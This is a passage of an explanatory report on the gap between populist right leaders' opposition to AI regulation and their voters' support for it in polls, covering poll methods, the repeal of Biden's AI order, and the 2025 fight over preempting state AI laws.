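# Populist leaders, their voters and AI regulation: polls and positions, 2023 to 2026

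## What is being compared, and what polls can show

AI regulation means the laws and official supervision that govern how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. The European Union has a general law, the AI Act. The United States has no federal equivalent and relies on state laws and, since September 2026, a voluntary accord in which six AI companies agreed to regulate themselves. On both continents, leaders of the populist right have mostly argued against binding rules, while polls usually find that most of their voters want such rules.

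"The gap" is the difference between a party leader's stated position on AI regulation and the position that most of that party's voters choose in polls. President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That same month, 61% of Republicans in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a survey of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. In Germany, Edgar Naujok, a member of parliament for the Alternative for Germany (AfD), praised Trump's loosening of AI rules in the party's press release *Germany Must Not Captivate Itself at Ai* (2025), whose machine-translated title means that Germany should not tie its own hands. Weeks earlier, 52%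 of AfD voters had preferred effective rules, even if that meant slower development, in YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025).

Neither pair matches perfectly. Trump was talking about speed, while the Georgia pollsters asked who should do the regulating, so a Republican could agree with him and still be among the 61%. Leaders also change their positions. In May 2026 White House officials said that Trump was considering federal tests of advanced models before release, which is far from having no rules. Any measurement of the gap therefore needs dates for both the leader's position and the poll. Ideally, the leader and the voters would also have answered the same question, but they rarely have.

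### The leaders and parties

The comparison covers the Republican Party under Trump, Germany's AfD, Marine Le Pen's National Rally in France, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy and Nigel Farage's Reform UK. Definitions of populism vary, but most emphasise a belief that a corrupt elite has led "the people" astray, according to Pew Research Center's *Right-Wing Populism in the Decade Since Brexit* (2026). The report classes all four European parties as right-wing populist. It describes the Republicans slightly more cautiously, as having moved in a populist direction since Trump's movement became the party's dominant force.

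The gap is especially awkward for populist parties because they claim to speak for ordinary people against an elite. A conventional pro-business party can side with industry against public opinion without contradicting itself, but a populist party has more to explain when its voters want rules for some of the richest companies in the world.

The five do not form a bloc. Chatham House's *The rise of Reform, the AfD and RN* (2025) describes a populist axis between Britain, France and Germany as unlikely. Trump and Meloni govern, while the National Rally and the AfD do not, so those two parties can promise to cut rules they do not have to administer. The National Rally holds 123 of 577 seats in the National Assembly, and the AfD holds 150 of 630 in the Bundestag.

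They differ on AI too. An AfD motion of June 2026, summarised in the Bundestag's *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* (2026), calls for cutting EU bureaucracy by at least 80%, or else for a new organisation that would keep Germany's access to the single market. A companion AfD motion differs from Trump's programme in calling for a publicly coordinated European AI platform, modelled on Airbus and working exclusively under European standards and legal supervision. In September 2026 the AfD's Tobias Ebenberger told the Bundestag that nobody could want a superintelligence that had escaped control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). Republicans also disagree among themselves. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's efforts to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

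### What a pollster may be asking

"Do voters want AI regulation?" is at least five questions, and the answers differ a good deal.

A pollster can describe one policy and ask whether people approve of it. The German institute forsa did this in May 2026 for the campaign group Campact. In *Einschätzungen zur Kontrolle und Regulierung von KI-generierten Inhalten* (2026), 92% of 1,002 respondents favoured stricter control of large technology companies and penalties for those that fail to delete AI-manipulated content, while 7% thought tighter controls unnecessary. Approval questions tend to produce large majorities like this one because respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

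A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two or more policies. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely American voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Such answers rank the options offered but show little about how much respondents like the one they chose. Some pollsters also omit a "don't know" option. The *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) from TechNet, a network of technology executives, required every voter surveyed to choose between one national AI policy and 50 state ones "even if neither is exactly right". On nearby questions about the same subject that did offer a "don't know" option, between 14% and 22% chose it.

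Some forced-choice questions mention a drawback. YouGov asked Germans to choose between effective regulation "even if this slows down the development of AI" and free development with less regulation. Of all adults, 59% chose regulation and 22% were unsure. That 59% is about a third lower than forsa's 92%, though part of the difference must come from the subject, since faked content online annoys people more directly than the general pace of AI development. Academic researchers use a more elaborate version, the conjoint experiment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one in which respondents see two invented proposals side by side and pick one. The proposals vary in whether their purpose is people's safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. From many such choices, the researchers can estimate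 how much each feature on its own affects which proposal people pick.

Whom voters trust to regulate AI is a separate question. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and they split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president and about one in ten choosing no regulation at all. A month earlier, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) had found 49% for Congress, 17% for the president and 14% for "someone else". The gap in support for Congress comes from the answer options, because Fox News listed the states and the industry separately, while TechNet offered only three options and left both under "someone else".

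Priority, or salience, is how much an issue matters to voters when they decide how to vote, and poll results on it depend largely on the format of the question. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, 40% answered "extremely" and 37% "very", but the question did not ask them to weigh AI against other issues. NetChoice's *79% say U.S. tech companies are key to America’s global leadership* (2025), a poll for a technology trade association, listed the biggest issues facing voters as the cost of living, immigration, and jobs and the economy. AI may well have become a higher priority since February 2025, given the year's run of security incidents, but a respondent who calls AI rules urgent may still rank them below the cost of living.

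A voter can support AI regulation, have doubts about it, and vote for a candidate who opposes it without being inconsistent. Linda, an invented example, is a retired bookkeeper in Ohio who supports a law that would make companies test their AI models. Given a choice between safety standards and no rules, she picks the standards, but she isn't sure she would keep the law if it let China get ahead. She trusts the federal agency that would run the tests "not a lot", because she suspects the companies would end up controlling it. Prices decide her vote, and in November she votes for a Republican who has promised to scrap the testing law.

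In a hypothetical group of 100 Republicans, 80 support the testing law, 30 trust the agency and 4 rank AI among the issues that decide their vote. A pollster who asks only about the law can accurately report 80% support. The senator who opposes the law risks losing at most four votes over it, and some of those four voters may also oppose it.

### Sampling error in a party subgroup

Pollsters interview only a sample of people, so a poll's result can differ from the true figure by chance. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. About 95 samples out of 100 would give a result within this margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is 3.1 percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and 7.5 with 170.

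YouGov interviewed 1,001 German adults, of whom 171 had voted AfD. Of those 171, 52% chose regulation, 18% chose free development and 30% did not know. With a sample this small, the share of all AfD voters who support regulation could be anywhere from about 44% to 60%, so the survey cannot establish that a majority want rules. It does show that more of them support regulation than free development, because the 34-point lead is much larger than its margin of error of about 11.5 points.

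Small subgroups are even less reliable for showing change. If two separate polls each include 170 AfD voters, a difference of less than about 10 or 11 points between them could be noise, so a rise from 52% to 60% over a year would not prove that opinion had changed.

Real margins of error are usually larger than the formula gives, because pollsters weight answers to match the population and weighting adds error. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, where the formula gives 3.1. Pollsters can get a smaller margin for a subgroup by surveying a large sample or by interviewing only that subgroup. The large sample in *AI Topline* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, includes 519 Republicans, for a margin a little over 4 points, but only 115 independents, for a margin of about 9. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026),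 conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI rules, covers 750 voters, all Republicans.

Polls also define a party's voters differently, so two polls of "Republicans" may have interviewed rather different people. ARI's sample leaves out people who merely lean Republican. YouGov sorts Germans by how they voted in 2025. Annenberg classes fewer than one respondent in ten as independent, against about a quarter in TechNet's June survey, which suggests that Annenberg counts leaners as partisans.

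### Wording and sponsors

A larger sample does not correct for a slanted question. The AI Policy Institute asked twice about banning a local data center, wording the ban identically but changing the alternative. When the alternative was a data center under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, 38% did. Across eight wordings about federal oversight in the same survey, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was always a majority, but a single quoted figure depends on which wording the writer picks.

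Question order matters too. TechNet asked voters twice to choose between one national policy and 50 state policies. In between, respondents heard that legislators had considered over 1,000 state AI bills that year, and that keeping up with 50 sets of laws would hurt small companies. One question mentioned the opposing view, that federal regulation is too slow. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76%, and TechNet's press release, *New Poll*, led with the 76%.

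On the other side, Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) reported that voters backed the states' right to pass their own AI rules by two to one. The group campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and it hired the same polling firm as TechNet, Morning Consult. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from Common Sense Media, an organisation concerned with children and media, found that 68% of Republicans opposed a ban on state regulation, but the question included a reason to oppose it, that a ban could roll back protections for children online. A voter could consistently side with the majority in all three polls, for example by wanting one national standard and her state's rules until it exists.

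The wording of ARI's survey also tilts its results. Several questions cite Trump, including the one on testing models before release, which 77% of Republican respondents supported, so the answers reflect views of Trump as well as of the policy. Another question offers two kinds of government safety review or "neither", and 9% chose neither. Because it gave respondents two attractive forms of review and didn't mention cost, combined support near 90% was very likely.

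The poll sponsors fall roughly into camps. The AI Policy Institute and ARI want AI safety rules, meaning legal duties on developers to prevent serious harm. The Tech Oversight Project, Common Sense Media and Campact approach regulation with other concerns. TechNet and NetChoice represent the industry. News organisations (Fox News, Politico, the Associated Press, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution) and universities (Pennsylvania, Maryland, Georgia) have less at stake in the results, but they can still write loaded questions. By Fox News's description, its December poll offered voters a choice between a "careful approach" and a rush to stay ahead of China, and the word "careful" probably favours the first option.

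A poll can still be useful when its sponsor has a declared interest. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed federal bans on state AI laws, says in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it worded its questions as neutrally as possible, and readers can check that against the questionnaire. Agreement between sponsors who want different things is more persuasive, as is a survey that gives respondents the arguments against a policy. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey that included the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Respondents were receptive to that argument, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress.

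### Three readings of the gap

If the gap between leaders and voters is real, as the range of poll sponsors suggests, voters may force their leaders to change. For that to happen, AI has to become important enough to voters that candidates lose votes over it, and leaders have to notice. In an Institute for Family Studies poll, most Americans said they would vote against a candidate over his position on AI. People say this about many issues, though, and an election is a much better test.

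The opposite reading is that voters will come to follow their leaders. Political scientists call this cue-taking, which means adopting a policy opinion because a trusted party or leader holds it. If it is happening, Republican support for rules should fall over the years while Democratic support holds. Cue-taking could still shift opinion, which has not yet divided firmly along party lines. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, AI regulation was one of the less polarised. Other evidence points away from cue-taking. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) traced support for legal rules mainly to whether people thought existing EU regulation adequate.

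It may also be that voters want rules but don't trust the available regulators to enforce them. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 39% of 1,800 voters trusted the Trump administration "not at all" to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Many of those were presumably Democrats, so the figure is weaker evidence about the president's own supporters than it seems. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she wanted both government and companies to be accountable. If enough voters want rules but distrust the regulators, a leader can block a popular rule for years without losing much support. A fall in Republican support when a pollster names the agency instead of asking about "rules" would be evidence for this explanation.

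## The repeal of Biden's AI order, 2023 to early 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can cancel. Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Between those dates Republican leaders settled on most of the arguments against regulation that they still use, and pollsters tested several of them on Republican voters.

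### What the order required

Most of the order consisted of tasks for agencies, such as writing guidance on testing. Its demands on the largest developers were in section 4.2, which required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies file reports if they were building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covered large general-purpose models that posed a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to pose one, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

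A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training from attackers, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it secured them. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

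Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. In 2023 start-ups and university laboratories were far below that threshold.

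Section 4.2 did not require a licence or a minimum test score, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. A company whose model did badly in red-teaming could still release it after sending in the results. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the section as an effort to monitor the models it covered and "(possibly)" to regulate them.

### The promise and the repeal

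Republicans promised in their July 2024 election platform to repeal the order. They called it dangerous and said it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. In its place, they promised AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing."

Trump repealed Biden's AI order along with about 70 others. The law firm Mintz (2025) judged the repeal partly symbolic, a way for Trump to set himself apart from Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected some of the agencies' completed work to survive unless the new administration objected to it. Later that week Trump signed his own AI order, directing agency heads to suspend or eliminate any policy made under Biden's order that might conflict with American dominance in AI. Eric Gastfriend, the director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that Trump's order was a placeholder until the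 administration had a full strategy, and that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told government leaders and executives at an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

### The leaders' case and how Republican voters received it

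Vance's argument about incumbents starts from the cost of compliance. Much of that cost is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, documentation and testers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can absorb this cost, but a small rival may have to sell itself or give up, so a rule meant to restrain the biggest companies can protect them. Vance told the Paris summit that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit.

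The question is fair and populist, but it is a weak objection to Biden's reporting duty because the threshold exempted every small developer. It is a stronger objection to rules that cover all AI products of a certain kind, such as mandatory tests for any hiring or lending system. It also applies to some extent to fixed thresholds, which reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

The argument about China is that American rules don't slow Chinese developers, that whoever leads will set the standards for everyone else, and that AI progress builds on itself, so a country that loses a year to paperwork may not catch up. Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, with Marco Rubio, made this case in their introduction to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and compared the contest to the space race. The plan, as quoted by RCR Wireless, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy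 at this early stage".

The most useful test of this argument on voters came from the Republican side. In May 2024 McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters for America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), in partnership with Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. The pollsters asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited its development. They then told respondents that slowing down could let the Chinese Communist Party become the world leader in AI, asked which of the two was the greater risk and how far they trusted the party to keep an agreement, and repeated the opening question.

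Among Republicans, support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for speed rose from 19% to 35%. That is a large shift after a few questions, and respondents heard no reply to the argument. Limits still led by 15 points. In the same poll, 47% of Republicans called Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk than rapid development, but only 35% ended up choosing speed. At least 12% were therefore more worried about China and still didn't choose speed.

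Polls sponsored by advocates of regulation gave similar results. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported an AI Policy Institute survey of nearly 1,000 people in July 2024. In it, 48% of Trump voters and 48% of Biden voters wanted a second Trump administration to put protecting Americans from AI harms above beating China. Among all respondents, safety led by 15 points. In a June poll by the same institute, 75% of both parties favoured a "careful controlled approach", according to *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (Tech Newsday, 2024). But the pollsters described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, and the alternative as moving quickly to build the most powerful systems. The July poll is the better guide, because a voter might want either of its options.

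Concern about China can also be an argument for AI rules. In January 2025, around the time of the repeal, the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked about cybersecurity requirements. It told respondents that supporters wanted to protect vital systems from adversaries like China, while opponents feared that burdensome regulation would deter innovation. Republicans sided with the supporters by 64% to 16%, almost the same result as among Democrats.

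The censorship argument is that an official who can fail a model for bias gets to define bias, which gives companies that need his approval an incentive to train their chatbots to share his politics. Users would never see the answers that this training removed. Elon Musk, then advising Trump, had warned about "woke AI", and Trump's second order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", according to *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*. Trump's demand is open to the same objection, because someone in government must decide which systems meet it.

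Vance had also concluded that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would protect free speech. In the July 2024 survey, only 31% of Trump voters agreed with him that open source was a solution to political bias. When asked to choose between more secure models that protected against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech, respondents chose the more secure models by 43 points.

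### The Maryland surveys

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation put the leaders' arguments to voters more thoroughly. It surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) describes the method. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal, rated strongly worded arguments for and against it, and then gave their own view. Experts on each side checked beforehand that the text was balanced and used the best arguments available. The program repeated much of the survey with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, shortly after the Action Plan came out.

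| Proposal for AI that makes decisions about people | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before use | 76% | 88% | 84% | 81% |
| Government audits of systems already in use | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data on request | 67% | 81% | 77% | 76% |

News reports described the 84% as support for government certification of AI. The proposal covered systems that decide matters such as who gets a loan, a job, food stamps or insurance cover for medical treatment. The government, or a third party it had verified, would test each new system for security, bias and compliance with the law, and a system that failed could not go into general use. This is stricter than anything in section 4.2 of Biden's order, but it concerns different technology, so the 84% isn't evidence of opinion on powerful general-purpose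 models. The 2024 survey also touched on those models, and 71% of Republicans favoured an international agency to monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects.

A one-line poll question records a first reaction, often from someone who has never heard the opposing arguments. Voters hear them during a campaign, and a large majority can shrink quickly once opponents raise cost and bureaucracy. The Maryland researchers presented those objections before asking for a decision. In the questionnaire for the second survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents read five arguments against testing, and between 65% and 73% of Republicans found each one convincing. The most convincing was that federal bureaucrats would insert their own bias into the tests, which is close to the leaders' censorship argument. Respondents read it last, just before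 deciding, and 84% of Republicans still favoured the proposal.

Republicans in the survey found the arguments for regulation more convincing, and two of them convinced 86%. One was that a fraud detection program had wrongly accused thousands of people claiming unemployment insurance, and the other was that AI companies were recklessly cutting corners on safety for profit. Vance and his voters therefore share a distrust of big technology companies, but he takes it as a reason to be wary of regulation that those companies request, while most Republicans in the survey took it as a reason to regulate them.

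The survey's design has weaknesses. The briefing listed harms that AI had already caused and compared the tests to those for new drugs, which probably raised support for the proposal. Respondents also weren't told Trump's position, so the survey can't show how many Republicans would have changed their minds on hearing it from him.

The rise in Republican support from 76% to 84% is also hard to interpret. The first sample was drawn from registered voters through one supplier, and the second from all adults through several online panels, with a response rate of 7.9%. More Republicans also found each argument against testing convincing in 2025 than in 2024. For the claim that the market would solve the problem, the share rose from 52% to 66%. It would be odd for testing and the objections to it to become more popular together, so a difference between the samples seems more likely than a real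 change of mind. Alternatively, Republicans may have become more comfortable with government tests once Trump ran the government.

### The gap in early 2025

One question in the July 2024 survey matches a leader's position unusually closely. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order, and the party was campaigning on that promise in its platform, but fewer than half of Republicans (43%) wanted the order cancelled.

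Biden's name probably accounts for much of the support that repeal had. Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to favour repealing his order. When the same pollsters asked what Trump should do about AI rules in general, 31% of Trump voters and 30% of Biden voters chose the strictest option. Another 44% of Trump voters chose to remove barriers while adding regulations to make AI safe, and 3% wanted to remove all regulations. The middle option is vague enough that someone who strongly favours deregulation could pick it, but it does include new safety rules. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, a separate AI Policy Institute poll of 1,132 registered voters, found that 71% thought the testing and monitoring of large training runs was important and should become stronger, while 10% thought it restricted companies unduly.

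Republicans in local government were at first more hesitant about AI oversight than the party's voters. Researchers surveyed local policymakers across the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A majority of respondents supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more strongly and consistently, but Republicans shifted markedly towards majority support between the two surveys. Both surveys took place before the Republican Party formally committed itself to repeal in its 2024 platform. The Republican officials had little stake in a race with China, and many expected AI to bring more surveillance and misinformation.

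Republicans were somewhat more enthusiastic about AI than Democrats. In the Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025), published just after the Paris speech, 45% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats felt excited or cautiously optimistic about it. Fathom (2024) had found that whether Americans felt excited or worried about AI varied far more by age than by party. It also found that the public wanted government guardrails by three to one but doubted that the government was equipped to create them.

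Trump repealed the order at little political risk. In the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, three quarters of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI to one who favoured a hands-off approach, but the largest group didn't know whether they trusted Biden or Trump more on AI.

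## The attempt to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

After Trump repealed Biden's order, the states were the main source of AI rules in the United States. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, Utah had required companies to disclose when customers were dealing with AI, and Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated systems. In 2025 Republican leaders in Washington tried to stop such laws through preemption, a federal rule that prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

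Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so Congress can preempt state rules. It normally replaces them with a federal rule. Car makers, for example, follow one set of federal safety standards, and no state can demand different brakes. The AI proposal of 2025 would have removed the states' rules and put nothing in their place. Much of the debate that followed, including the debate over what voters wanted, was about the lack of a federal replacement.

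### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the proposal on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The proposal would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted exceptions for general laws that happen to cover AI and for laws meant to help AI spread. The House also exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A state could therefore still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot for fraud, but could not have fined a chatbot company for failing to tell users they were talking to a machine.

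Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule restricts provisions in budget bills that are not mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. To stay eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a state would have to observe a "temporary pause" on its AI laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. BEAD pays for fast internet connections in places that lack them, many of which are in Republican states.

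Senators never agreed on how much money a state could lose by regulating AI. BEAD was worth $42.45 billion, and Cruz's provision set aside another $500 million for AI projects. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the provision on 27 June as long as the condition applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Cruz said any state could turn down its share and keep regulating. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text would let the Commerce Department take back BEAD money it had already committed to states.

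The new money averages $10 million per state, and the whole programme averages about $850 million. A large state might well give up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but few governors could give up $850 million. If Cantwell read the text correctly, the condition would therefore have worked almost like the House's ban.

Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Besides the arguments about small companies and China, supporters argued that without it a company would have to satisfy 50 legislatures. Reading every new law would cost money, but a company can usually build one product to the strictest law and sell it everywhere, unless two states make contradictory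 demands. The more serious complaint is that the strictest legislature then sets the rules for people in other states, who didn't elect it.

Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the party's leaders in Congress on 27 June to remove the provision from the bill. They praised the rest of the bill, endorsed Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, and urged Congress to adopt federal protections like their own. They objected to giving up existing state laws for "as-yet-unwritten regulations", and to doing so in a budget bill without a public debate. Ron DeSantis of Florida did not sign the request, but by November he was criticising the White House on the same subject.

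Forty state attorneys general also opposed the provision, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Some opponents overstated the danger. The Institute for Family Studies warned that the moratorium would block many state laws against pornographic deepfakes, but the House's exemption for criminal penalties would have preserved those that make such images a crime.

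### How the Senate removed it

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that the moratorium would undo her state's AI laws. On 30 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted certain kinds of state law. She withdrew from the deal that night, saying "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. She then helped to force a vote on the provision, and early on 1 July the Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) reports. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

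The 99 votes to delete the moratorium overstate the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted to delete it, though he presumably still supported it. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators had nothing to gain from defending the provision on the record. Cruz claimed that the five-year version would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had kept to the deal, but the Senate never voted on that version, so his claim was not tested. Blackburn objected because she wanted federal protections first, and she left room for preemption afterwards.

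Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on preemption. In September Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The White House campaigned for the idea, and Sanders, DeSantis and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, criticised it, according to Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*. That attempt also failed.

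### Trump's order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so he told federal officials to work against these laws in other ways.

The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance by arguing that a state was unconstitutionally regulating commerce beyond its borders. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of the programme that does not pay for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Trump was reviving, for part of BEAD, the kind of condition the Senate had just deleted. Other agencies were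 to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their grants.

The Federal Communications Commission was also told to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was told to explain when its powers override state laws that require AI models to change "truthful outputs".

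Trump cited Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of such a law. Suppose a lender's model predicts, correctly on average, that applicants from certain districts default more often, and most of those applicants are Black. A state that penalises unequal results may push the lender to adjust the scores. Under Trump's order, that adjustment counts as making the model deceive its users. Defenders of such laws would answer that a score can be accurate about a group but unfair to an individual who would have repaid the loan, and that the lender, not the model, decides what to do with the score. The phrase "truthful outputs" presupposes the order's view.

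Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. They could add other exemptions later.

These exemptions cover only the proposal to Congress. The order does not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House gave a broader assurance that it would leave child-safety laws alone, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), but that assurance had no legal force.

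Colorado has since replaced the law that Trump singled out. Under Senate Bill 189, passed in 2026, developers of automated decision systems must tell the businesses that use them about each system's purpose, training data and known limitations. People can ask for a human review of important decisions that go against them. The order may have hastened the change, but Colorado's business community and several of its state leaders had already criticized the old law, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026).

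### What each side's polls asked

Opponents of the moratorium mostly asked voters whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, Common Sense Media had Echelon Insights, a polling firm founded by Republican strategists, ask 1,022 voters about putting a ten-year preemption of state AI rules in the budget bill. Overall, 59% opposed it, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In the same survey, 81% agreed that states shouldn't have to stand aside for ten years while AI moves so fast, but this is weak evidence because the statement included an argument for agreeing with it.

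*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov. On 18 June they asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Respondents opposed it by 55% to 18%, with 27% unsure, and Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points. In November, when a ban on state AI laws seemed likely to be added to the defence bill, the institute asked about adding such a provision to "a military spending bill", and 57% opposed it while 19% supported it.

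Among Trump voters in the November poll, 43% were opposed, 25% in favour and 32% unsure. The institute's summary mentions majorities across parties, but 43% is only a plurality. Some of those opposed may also have objected more to putting the policy in a military spending bill than to the policy itself. The institute counts as further evidence a September survey in which voters preferred, by nine to one, making chatbots safer for children to advancing and subsidising the AI industry, "such as preemption". But voters who dislike subsidies for technology companies could have given that answer whatever they thought of preemption.

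Supporters of preemption asked whether there should be one set of rules or many. In TechNet's November 2025 survey of 1,978 registered voters, 71% chose a single national policy over "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and 75% did so after hearing more, mostly from the industry's side. TechNet's summary overstates one result by reporting that 68% thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The statement respondents read was about "national security standards", which few people would want local governments to set.

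The Republican polling firm Fabrizio Ward asked 1,000 registered voters a fairer version of the question on 15–17 December, a few days after Trump signed his order. Building America's Future, a conservative advocacy group, sponsored the poll. Reyner (2025), writing for the conservative outlet Newsmax, reported that 53% thought it better to have one national standard set by the federal government, 33% preferred to let each state set its own, which "could be different from national regulations", and 14% chose neither. Trump voters, Harris voters and swing voters all preferred the national standard by double-digit margins.

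| Sponsor and date | What respondents had to judge | All voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
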